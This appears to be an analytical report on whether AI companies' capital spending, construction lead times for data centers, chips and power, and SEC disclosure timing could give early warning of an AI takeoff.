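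In Epoch AI's GATE model, a single imaginary planner makes all the world's investment decisions, knows in advance how AI will develop, and tries to make total consumption over time as valuable as possible. Epoch's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that this planner invests long before AI produces much, because automating sooner brings such large gains later. The planner's investment in computing can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the actual level when Epoch published the model.

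In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate that, with their model's default settings, optimal AI investment for 2025 would be $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Because real investors lack the foresight of the model's planner, Potlogea and Ho also tried a version with an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. That change, combined with an assumption that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, cut the figure to about 15% of world output.

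The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data spent $381 billion in 2025, less than 2% of the model's $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho can't pin down the reason for the gap. Investors may fear regulation and taxes, doubt that robots will soon do physical work, or see mistakes in the model. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors in 2025 did not expect the automation that the model's planner knows is coming. Epoch itself advises against taking the model's numbers literally, which leaves the claim that investors who expect automation spend before it arrives.

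*GATE* supports early spending only in takeoffs that run through the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho explain that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, can't happen in the model, because software could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, for example more than 1,000%. The model therefore gives no evidence either way about spending in an AI research takeoff that happens inside a single company's data centers.

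### Running on chips already installed

Epoch's *GATE* model helps to show how Forethought's simulated explosion can happen without new chips. In *GATE*, a better chip design affects only chips bought afterwards, whereas better software raises the useful output of every chip a company already owns. The model also assumes that existing chips lose about 30% of their capacity each year to wear and obsolescence. At that rate, a company that bought no chips for seven months would lose less than a fifth of its computing power, while in Forethought's median case its software would double in efficiency 24 times.

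AI companies can also move chips from serving customers to training. Even if long lead times slow the growth of total computing power, Epoch expects leading AI companies to be able to increase the computing power they use for training fivefold a year for another year or two, by giving training a larger share. Suppose a company's total doubles each year and training starts with 10% of it. To grow fivefold a year, training would need 25% of the total after one year, 62.5% after two, and more than the company has after three. For the first two years, training would use five times as much computing power each year as the year before, while the company's capex would show only the usual doubling.

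Software progress makes it easier to move chips from serving customers to research. If a better algorithm halves the number of chips needed to serve customers, the company can move the other half to research without turning anyone away. The company can also rent computing. Wachter and Wachter note that when a large technology company rents from a specialist such as CoreWeave, it counts the payment as an operating expense, not as capex. CoreWeave's own chip purchases are capex, but if it rents out chips it already has, neither company's capex changes.

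### Would better AI bring more orders?

Companies might still order more chips because better software makes each one more valuable, and Wachter and Wachter's model has this effect. When productivity jumps, the number of machines doesn't change at first, so one more machine earns much more than it costs. With a 2.7-fold jump and a capital share of one third, that machine earns almost twice as much as before, and companies want to buy more until their capital has also grown 2.7-fold.

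Whether demand for chips rises depends on how much more AI work people want when it gets cheaper. If the cost halves and customers ask for three times as much, demand for chips rises by half. If they ask for only 50% more, it falls by a quarter. In a takeoff the first case looks more likely. The AI would be getting more capable as well as cheaper, so it could do work that nobody could buy before. Its developer would also be one of its own largest customers, with many experiments to run.

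When chip suppliers are already working at full capacity, extra orders at first only lengthen waiting lists or raise prices. Purchase commitments would therefore rise first, and capital spending might then rise just because chips cost more. Where an AI company rents its computing, as OpenAI does from Amazon, the cloud company also has to agree to a contract before it orders the servers.

Better AI would probably lead companies to spend more at some point in almost any takeoff, but the increase is less likely to come early enough to serve as a warning. A company first has to notice the improvement, trust it and find the money. If the takeoff lasted a few weeks, the chips the company ordered would arrive after it was over, though the company would probably still want them.

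### What interest rates add

If investors expected a takeoff in the economic sense, orders for chips should not be the only thing to move. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise as well. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the standard formula,

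real interest rate = *ρ* + *θg*

where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would lift the real rate from 3% to 11%. Fear of a disastrous takeoff works in the same direction, since people who doubt they will live to spend their savings also save less. Bond prices therefore offer a check on capex, and they come from a huge market instead of a handful of companies.

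The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, including the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It compares each indicator's average over the past year with the range predicted from data up to 2019. In June 2026 it rated real rates as neutral evidence because they were elevated but not decisively outside the historical range, and it found no decisive evidence of takeoff overall. Since it uses one-year averages, a sudden jump in rates would take months to show up fully in the tracker.

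A measure closer to capital spending, the share of computers and similar equipment in all business equipment, counted as mild evidence of a takeoff. But that share had only returned to its level of the early 2000s, just after the dot-com boom, which did not lead to a takeoff.

Interest rates can stay calm even when companies expect a lot from AI. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises by about three points. The growth in their model comes from rare jumps that may never happen, and safe bonds are most valuable to their owners if they don't. Calm rates are therefore evidence against a widespread, confident belief in explosive growth soon, but not against a belief in large, uncertain gains. They also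 provide little evidence about a takeoff confined to AI research.

### Expectations already in the figures

Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment "high" for robustness, the same as trends in computing power and above specific predictions of when AI will reach human level. They think it shows the industry's belief in near-term progress, and they name bubbles and underinvestment as its main limitation. The rating covers how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. By their own account, even the independence is doubtful, because the companies that invest most are often those making the boldest forecasts. Spending alone cannot distinguish well-founded expectations of a takeoff from an investment boom that ends in disappointment.

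Today's spending figures already reflect high expectations for AI, which also leaves less room for a further jump. OpenAI announced its Stargate project, a $500 billion plan to build data centers, in January 2025. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's capex for 2027 rests partly on OpenAI's commitment to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. If OpenAI became much more optimistic in 2027, it could start by using capacity it had already ordered. Forecasts for 2026 put capex across the five companies at about $755 billion, 98% more than in 2025 and equal to 2.4% of US output, so a company would need an extraordinary increase to stand out.

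Wachter and Wachter's formula gives a rough idea of how much capital spending depends on what companies expected. Suppose companies have seen a 50% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump, as the paper assumes for a two-year window, and the chance then drops to the 4% a year it estimates for the long run. If the jump comes, companies want 60% more capital, compared with 170% more if they had seen only a 4% chance beforehand. If the jump doesn't come, they want about 40% less capital than they have, and spending collapses even though AI is no less productive than before.

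## Measured lead times for data centers, chips and power

Every investment project in Kydland and Prescott's model takes four quarters. Real AI data centers take from about one year to more than three, depending on what the owner already has on the site and how long it waits for power. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public measurements, tracking large sites, mostly in the United States, through satellite images, permits and company statements.

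### How Epoch AI times a data center

Epoch AI records three milestones for each site. Construction starts when workers visibly begin to clear land or a local permit confirms the start. The site becomes operational at the first sign that it is running or drawing power. The third milestone is when its total power capacity, including cooling, passes one gigawatt (GW).

Outsiders rarely see the day a data center building starts operating, so Epoch AI estimates it. It assumes that fitting out the interior, installing server racks and connecting the network take 150 days after the roof is finished. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before counting the site as operational.

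The rule about missing equipment matters a good deal at a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's dated construction record, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, shows that the fourth building had its roof by 26 September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the building began operating around 23 May 2026, at least 239 days later.

Even the May date is partly a guess, because a finished building full of working servers can look the same from above as one whose servers are still being installed. The building at Abilene looked complete from above in March, and Epoch AI had counted about 0.6 GW there as operational. On 22 April, Oracle announced that 200 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment was running there, equivalent to about 0.3 GW with cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the seven US sites in that project, records the correction.

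When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site contains, it estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, for example by counting the fans on the roof. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80% of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Many Amazon buildings are harder to measure because they have no visible cooling equipment. The images and permits Epoch AI uses come at irregular intervals, so a site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time Epoch AI sees that it has passed 1 GW.

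Measured build times can differ by months depending on the chosen starting point. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the start of Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to February 2024, when land clearing began. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates it to September 2024 and describes the campus as fully operational in October 2025. At that time, the campus had less than a fifth of the computing power Epoch AI expects it to have when complete.

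According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has started and completion looks likely. The sample therefore leaves out many failed projects, and its build times exclude the months spent finding land, negotiating for electricity and applying for permits. Abilene, for example, had a substation in 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the first two buildings. Epoch AI also estimates that it covers only 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

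### From one year to more than three

In November 2025, the time from the start of a data center's construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The lower end was a projection for the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, which xAI (now called SpaceXAI) expected to bring to one gigawatt in 12 months.

Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would pass one gigawatt, and these forecasts can be checked against its later data. Epoch AI now reports IT power, the capacity available to servers, networks and storage. The table converts this to total power with Epoch AI's usual overhead factors, 1.2 for sites run by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the others. The table combines Epoch AI's site records, its dated list of capacities and its totals at the end of November 2026.

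| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate of total power | Time from land clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1.05 GW in late March 2026 | About 25 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 0.7 GW in early April, 1.3 GW in mid-June | 13 to 16 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 0.8 GW in late November | Not yet there |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.8 GW in late November | Not yet there |
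| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 0.9 GW in September, 1.2 GW in November | About 29 months |

All five sites missed the forecast, although Epoch AI made it no more than eight months ahead. Three were between two and four months late. Some of the gap may come from better measurement, as at Abilene. Epoch AI's margin of error is also wide enough that Fayetteville and Prometheus could already have passed one gigawatt. Still, a forecast made halfway through construction was wrong by about a quarter or more.

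xAI built Colossus 2 quickly because it started with an existing warehouse. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing the land beside the warehouse in February 2025, the first 110,000 processors were running by October, and 946 MW of IT power was in place by June 2026. xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. An earlier Memphis site, Colossus 1, was also built inside an existing industrial building and took 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*.

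Early reports made even this project look faster than it was. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported 200 MW running six months after the company bought the warehouse in March 2025. Epoch AI's satellite image from September shows enough cooling for 200 MW but turbines that were not yet fully connected, and Epoch AI dates the first working servers to October.

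Other sites take much longer to build. Meta cleared the land for its Hyperion campus in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first computing power there in January 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin had 369 MW of IT power in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be working by September 2027.

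Part of the delay in Wisconsin was Microsoft's choice. The company told Wisconsin Public Radio that it paused the second phase to evaluate the project's scope and recent changes in technology, Data Center Dynamics reported. By May 2026 workers had regraded the land for a new nine-building design, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. A company that believed AI was about to become far more valuable might not have paused, so build times from calmer periods could overstate how long an urgent project would take.

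### Projects that slip or never start

SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction, followed 138 US data center projects due to open in 2025, totaling 9 GW, or 82% of the capacity added that year. In its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), the median project opened five months sooner than older planning models assumed, and large sites took no longer than small ones. SynMax credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures.

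The fastest project in the sample was a Meta site that housed servers in fabric tents while the concrete for the permanent buildings was still curing. Workers began clearing the land on 27 April 2025, and the first structures were up eight weeks later. Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average, so the tents probably explain the speed better than anything about Meta.

SynMax sells its forecasts to companies that plan data centers, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. It measures the five-month gain against old planning assumptions, which may have been too pessimistic. The median excludes tent projects and extreme delays. Very large campuses made up 94% of the sample, which leaves about eight smaller projects for comparison.

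The median also leaves out projects that never start. Developers had said they would open nearly 600 projects in 2026, totaling more than 30 GW. By April, SynMax expected about 200 projects and 10 GW to open that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, had a shorter list of 140 projects totaling 16 GW and expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed. The causes were scarce power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment.

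Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that Sightline had found no sign of construction on up to 11 GW of the data center capacity planned for 2026, and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. At that pace, almost none of that capacity could have opened on time. The Financial Times later used SynMax's images to estimate that about 40% of projects were at risk of delay, some by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied that they were behind schedule.

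Announcements are therefore a poor guide to spending, and companies can also abandon projects at an early stage. Microsoft slowed or paused several early-stage projects in 2025, including one in Ohio, and cancelled some leases, according to analysts cited by Fortune (2025). OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900 MW site, so total investment hardly changed.

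### Chips, packaging and memory

Data centers need chips, and new chip plants take longer to build than data centers. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to production for plants begun between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days worldwide and 736 in the United States.

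TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, where crews worked around the clock, took about 32 months. Working around the clock may have saved most of a year, although the Kumamoto plant's chips are also less advanced and easier to make.

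Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, can be expanded faster. TSMC more than doubled its capacity for the main type in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025, but demand still exceeded supply. A packaging line needs less equipment than a chip plant and can go into an existing building, so money and urgency have sped up expansion more here than anywhere else in the supply chain.

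AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build a new memory plant in Cheongju. It opened the plant's clean room in October 2025, slightly ahead of schedule, but still had to install and test the machines. That month it said customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output of ordinary and high-bandwidth memory. A buyer who then decided to spend more could probably have got extra memory only by taking another buyer's place.

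ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It sold 40 of them in 2022, and in November of that year it aimed to raise its capacity to 90 a year by 2025 or 2026. Doubling output would thus take three or four years, even with customers eager to buy. ASML's specialised suppliers, such as the maker of its mirrors, also have to expand.

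### Turbines, transformers and the grid

Electricity can delay a project for longer than construction does. In late 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to have about 80 GW of orders and reserved production slots by the end of the year and to reach 20 GW of annual output by mid-2026. At that rate, the queue alone would take four years to clear. The company planned to raise annual output to 24 GW by 2028, which would shorten the same queue by only about eight months.

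The average wait for a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity on its way to a site, rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, and large units took 80 to 210 weeks, according to a 2024 report by the US government's National Infrastructure Advisory Council. Higher demand lengthened these waits. A rich buyer can reserve units before it has a site for them, but other buyers then wait longer.

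New grid connections take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two years in 2008. Those projects were power plants. Data centers go through different procedures, but both may have to wait for the same new transmission lines. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), these lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

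Companies can't pay to skip most of these queues, but they can pay for alternatives. Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will generate their own electricity from natural gas, which should save time but make the sites more expensive. The sites also compete for turbines, so generating power on site gets harder as more companies do it. Most of the measurements for chips and power date from before the 2026 spending surge, and waits may well be longer now.

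### What one gigawatt costs, quarter by quarter

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Its current figure of $38 billion is lower only because it is per gigawatt of IT power, which includes networks and storage as well as servers. Dividing $44 billion by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14 gives roughly the current figure.

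The example below spreads the $44 billion over nine quarters. The payment schedule is invented, but the construction times roughly follow Abilene, where the first building began operating 16 months after land clearing. The company signs its construction contracts in the first two quarters and pays the builders as they work. It then orders servers in four batches of $7.5 billion. Each batch arrives two quarters after the order. One quarter later, it starts running and payment is due. Capex here counts assets when the company receives them.

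| Quarter | New commitments | Capex | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2 | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 3 | $7.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 4 | $7.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 5 | $7.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 6 | $7.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 7 | 0 | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
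| 8 | 0 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | $7.5 billion |

After a year, the company has committed $29 billion, about two thirds of the total, but its capex is only $8 billion. The company records most of its capex in the four quarters when the servers arrive. Companies that report capex as cash paid would show the jump a quarter later, in the sixth quarter.

A company can adjust its spending on servers much faster than its spending on buildings. If the company already has buildings with electricity and cooling but no chips, it can order servers immediately and receive them in the third quarter, so capex jumps two quarters sooner than at a new site. It can also put off later batches of servers if demand disappoints, whereas a half-finished building is worth little until it is complete.

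Servers can abruptly add to the cost of a site, as they did at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimate of the value of the equipment working there rose by $17.2 billion in ten weeks, from $18.6 billion on 6 April 2026 to $35.8 billion on 15 June. Epoch AI values the equipment working on a given date and does not track payments, so the company may have paid earlier or later.

The example's two-quarter delivery time is optimistic when suppliers have sold out. If servers took four quarters to arrive, the company would have to order the first batch in quarter one to keep the same opening date, and its commitments would rise even further ahead of its capex.

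### How ordinary firms compare

AI companies take roughly as long to build as ordinary businesses did decades ago, even though they are in a hurry and have a lot of money. Thomas Mayer's *Plant and Equipment Lead Times* (1960), a survey of companies, found that projects took an average of 21 months from the decision to invest to completion, with larger projects given more weight. Petya Koeva's *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (2000), a study of investment by listed US companies, found that new plants took around two years to build in most industries.

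The three sites that reached one gigawatt took between 13 and 29 months from land clearing, while Mayer's 21-month figure also includes planning. Counting from the decision to build, a typical gigawatt site probably takes longer than the projects in his survey. But it is far bigger than an ordinary factory, and parts of it start operating long before the whole site is finished.

Long lead times should make spending predictable, because companies know a year ahead much of what they will build. Owen Lamont tested this in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (2000), using a US government survey of firms' investment plans. The plans explained more than three quarters of the variation in yearly inflation-adjusted growth of total US business investment.

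Lamont's results are good support for using capex guidance as an early signal, with two reservations. Lamont studied the whole economy, where one firm's surprises partly cancel another's, while a handful of companies make most AI investment and tend to revise their plans in the same direction. Also, the previous year's plans would not include an unexpected takeoff, so investors would have to look for revisions to guidance instead of relying on the original figure.

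### If a company decided today

Suppose a company that spends $40 billion a quarter on capex decides to build three extra one-gigawatt sites, each with the payment schedule above. Its new commitments rise by $24 billion in the first quarter. Its capex rises by only $3 billion, or 7.5%, then by 15% in each of the next two quarters and 22.5% in the fourth. In the fifth quarter, when the first servers arrive, it rises by 79%.

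If the company could find enough buildings with power already connected, it could receive the first $22.5 billion of servers in the third quarter and raise its capex by 56%. Most data center shells already have a tenant. At OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, five buildings had roofs in September 2026 but none was operating, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. A company in a hurry could buy out another tenant's lease or convert an existing building, as Meta did at Prometheus, which began as a conventional data center in 2017.

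The extra servers are harder to get. Three sites of this size need about 3.4 GW of IT power, while the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracked at the end of November 2026 had 15.7 GW in total. One company could get that many chips by outbidding its rivals, but then the rivals would get fewer.

The companies together can't get more chips that quickly by spending more. They could add packaging capacity within about a year, but making more memory and processors requires new clean rooms, which take about 18 months to three and a half years, and some of that production also requires more ASML machines. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but companies ordered much of the equipment well before it arrived on site.

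## How and when spending becomes public

A company that decides to build more data centers may sign the first contracts within weeks, but outsiders usually find out when it next reports to investors. Listed companies in the United States report on a fixed calendar, so the reporting lag depends largely on how far into the quarter the company signs.

### The filing calendar

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report quarterly since 1970. They file a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and an annual report, Form 10-K, after the fourth. The largest companies have 40 days to file a 10-Q and 60 days to file a 10-K.

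Suppose such a company's financial year ends in December. If it orders servers on 30 September, the report covering the order is due 40 days later, on 9 November. An order placed on 1 July goes into the same report, so its lag is 131 days. For orders spread evenly over the first three quarters, the lag averages about 85 days. Orders from the last quarter go into the 10-K, due on 1 March, so their lag runs from 60 to 151 days and averages about 105. Over the whole year, the average is about 90 days.

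The biggest technology companies report earlier than they have to. They publish an earnings release, which summarises the quarter's results, and hold a conference call the same day, on which executives answer analysts' questions and usually give the capex guidance. These are the dates for the four quarters of 2025.

| Quarter ended | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 24 April | 30 April | 30 April | 1 May |
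| 30 June 2025 | 23 July | 30 July | 30 July | 31 July |
| 30 September 2025 | 29 October | 29 October | 29 October | 30 October |
| 31 December 2025 | 4 February | 28 January | 28 January | 5 February |

The companies reported 23 to 36 days after the quarter ended, and 30 days on average. An order placed on a random day therefore took about 75 days on average to become public. The longest delay was 127 days, for an Amazon order placed on 1 October. These companies usually file the full report on the same day as the earnings release or soon after, so the legal deadlines overstate their lag by a couple of weeks.

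Much of this disclosure is voluntary. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to relax the reporting calendar, points out that companies have no general duty to publish earnings, hold calls or give guidance. Companies that do publish earnings must send the release to the SEC, but an independent accountant doesn't have to review it first, as one must for a 10-Q. The proposal also cites research by Shuping Chen and colleagues, which found that companies that stopped giving earnings guidance had performed worse and faced more uncertain conditions than companies that continued. That research concerned profits, not capex, but a takeoff would make conditions very uncertain, and executives might stop forecasting their spending when outsiders most wanted to know it.

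Companies generally have four business days to file a Form 8-K, which covers particular events between the regular reports. That would be quick enough for almost any takeoff, but few orders for chips or buildings trigger a filing. The duty applies to important contracts outside the ordinary course of business, and buying servers is ordinary business for a cloud company. A contract can also be important for one side and routine for the other. In September 2025, CoreWeave filed an 8-K about a contract under which Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Outsiders learned of Meta's plan this way because CoreWeave was much smaller than Meta, whose capex in that quarter alone was more than $19 billion.

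### The lines that look ahead

How early an outsider sees a rise in spending depends more on which figure they read than on the exact filing date. In the earlier example, a company adding three one-gigawatt sites signs $24 billion of extra contracts in the first quarter, but its capex jumps only in the fifth, when the servers arrive. If it reports 30 days after each quarter ends, investors can see the contracts about four months after the decision and the jump in capex after about 16 months.

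Besides capex guidance and purchase commitments, companies publish two other forward-looking figures. The first covers leases that have been signed but have not begun. A company does not put a data center lease on its balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building, but it does describe the lease in the notes to its accounts. The second is remaining performance obligations, the future revenue that customers have promised under signed contracts.

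Oracle's report for the quarter that ended on 30 November 2025 shows how differently these lines can move.

| Oracle | Quarter to 31 August 2025 | Quarter to 30 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in the quarter | $8.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Capex guidance for the financial year | About $35 billion | About $50 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | About $100 billion | $248 billion |
| Customers' contracted future payments | $455 billion | $523 billion |

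Oracle disclosed its capex, guidance and customer contracts when it published its results on 10 December. The biggest change was in its lease commitments, which appeared only in the 10-Q that followed. They had grown about two and a half times in three months, while capex had grown by about 40%. Nearly all of the leases were for data centers and cloud capacity, and Oracle expected them to begin at various dates up to its 2028 financial year.

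Customers' contracts can give an even earlier sign, because a cloud company often signs up the customer before it orders all the equipment. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The companies announced the deal at once, but Microsoft's published total of contracted future revenue did not include it until 28 January 2026, 92 days later. That total had risen to $625 billion, and about 45% of it depended on whether OpenAI, which was losing money at the time, could pay.

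Until 2021 the SEC required companies to include a table of contractual obligations in their annual reports. It now asks them to describe their important cash needs in their own way, which is partly why outsiders have trouble comparing one company's commitments with another's.

The accounts also don't separate chips used to serve customers from chips used for research. Alphabet reports capex for the whole company, so a reader can't tell how much went to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

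### What private developers can keep to themselves

Private companies don't file 10-Qs, and for most of their history OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to publish accounts. They announced revenue and funding when they chose to, and journalists reported other figures from unnamed sources. US law can force a private company to start reporting if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, but companies can usually arrange their share plans to stay below the shareholder limit.

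Some information becomes public through business partners' financial reports. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has to include its share of OpenAI's results in its own. In the quarter to September 2025, that share reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Analysts worked out from this that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion that quarter. The method gives one number a quarter, and it works only while a listed company holds a large enough stake.

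A developer that wants to list its shares has to publish several years of audited accounts in a registration statement, usually Form S-1. It can first send the SEC a confidential draft, but it has to publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. The public could therefore first see a private AI company's spending commitments all at once, on a date the company picks.

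Listed companies don't always have to publish quarterly results. Two Chinese developers of large AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Hong Kong exchange requires results twice a year, within two months of the end of the half-year and three months of the end of the year. If one of them placed an order on 1 January, the results covering it could come out as late as 31 August, 242 days later.

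### The proposal to report twice a year

American companies may soon have a similar option. On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting any company that files quarterly reports replace its three 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report, Form 10-S. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains that the new form would contain the same information as a 10-Q, adapted to six months, and that large companies would have the same 40 days to file it. A company would choose each year by ticking a box on its annual report, and it couldn't switch partway through the financial year to delay disclosing something sensitive.

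With a 10-S, an order on 30 June would still become public within 40 days, but an order on 1 January could take 220 days. The average for the first half of the year would be 130 days instead of 85. Orders in the second half would become public in the 10-K, after 60 to 243 days. The average over the whole year would rise by about seven weeks, from about 90 days to about 141.

Half-yearly totals can also hide a change of pace, because a company filing a 10-S would not have to report the two quarters separately. If its capex was $40 billion in the first quarter and $120 billion in the second, readers would see only the half-year total of $160 billion. If the total for the previous six months was $80 billion, they could tell that spending had doubled, but not that it had tripled from the first quarter to the second.

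Large companies will probably keep publishing something every quarter. When the United Kingdom stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies had given them up by the end of 2015, according to a study the SEC cites. The SEC assumes that 20% of about 6,000 affected companies would switch. *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026), The Legal 500's summary of a conference for company lawyers, reports that speakers expected analysts to object if larger companies switched, and thought those companies might therefore keep sending quarterly figures to the SEC on Form 8-K.

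Giant companies have little financial reason to report less often. The SEC puts the average saving at $198,000 a year per company. Even many times that would be a tiny sum for a company like Alphabet, which spent $198,000 on capex about every 30 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. Secrecy could be a stronger motive. The SEC acknowledges that less frequent reports would delay the release of competitively sensitive information, and in the AI industry, a company's latest computing purchases are among the most sensitive information it has.

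But a quarterly release without a 10-Q behind it would probably leave out the most useful details. After Austria relaxed its rules for leading listed companies, Tobias Bornemann and colleagues, also cited by the SEC, found that only a few companies stopped publishing quarterly reports, while most kept the report but dropped the notes. US companies describe their purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started in the notes or the accompanying discussion. If Oracle had been filing half-yearly, with its first half ending in August 2025, investors could still have seen its capex in December but might not have learned about the $248 billion of leases until the annual report, due at the end of April 2026.

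The effect could be greatest for a newly listed AI company, which could choose half-yearly reporting on its S-1 before publishing any quarterly report. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) describes a separate SEC proposal under which a company of any size would count as one of the largest filers only after five years of reporting. Smaller filers have 45 days for interim reports and, at present, 90 days for annual ones. If those deadlines applied, a newly listed developer could sign a contract on 1 July and first disclose it in its annual report on 31 March, 273 days later. It could disclose more voluntarily, and investors might insist on it.

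Most people who wrote to the SEC opposed half-yearly reporting. Mondaq's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) counts more than 63,000 individual letters by the 6 July deadline, about 99% of them against. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that the total had passed 170,000 by 8 August. Many of the letters followed a template, so the totals are better evidence of how well the campaign worked than of the proposal's merits.

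The more informative objections came from people who use the reports. The Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group, surveyed 14 members with $6.1 trillion in assets, and 62% called quarterly reports highly important, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street regulator should stick to quarterly reports, investor groups say*. The American Accounting Association warned that accounting problems could go unnoticed for longer. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that financial advisers' groups said the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for their clients. JPMorgan and Nasdaq supported the proposal, partly because they think it would let companies focus more on the long term.

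The SEC had not adopted the rule by late November 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026), though its forecast covers several proposals together. A company with a December year-end could hardly switch before its 2027 financial year. The firm also doubts that the reforms will outlast the present administration, and a later SEC could restore the old rule.

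### Faster sources

Salman Arif and Emmanuel De George found, in research the SEC cites, that investors in companies that report less often rely more on news from similar companies, but that this does not fully make up for the missing reports. For AI spending, other sources include suppliers, customs offices, national statisticians, rental markets and satellites, and several of these provide data much sooner than the companies do.

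Taiwan requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month, so TSMC's sales become public 10 to 40 days after they occur. Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and other Taiwanese companies that assemble AI servers publish on the same schedule, and their sales are closer to what ends up in a data center. TSMC's monthly figure combines AI chips with chips for phones and cars, and it moves with the exchange rate because TSMC reports in Taiwan dollars. It also reflects shipments rather than orders, so if TSMC's factories are full, a sudden doubling of orders would not raise the next month's revenue.

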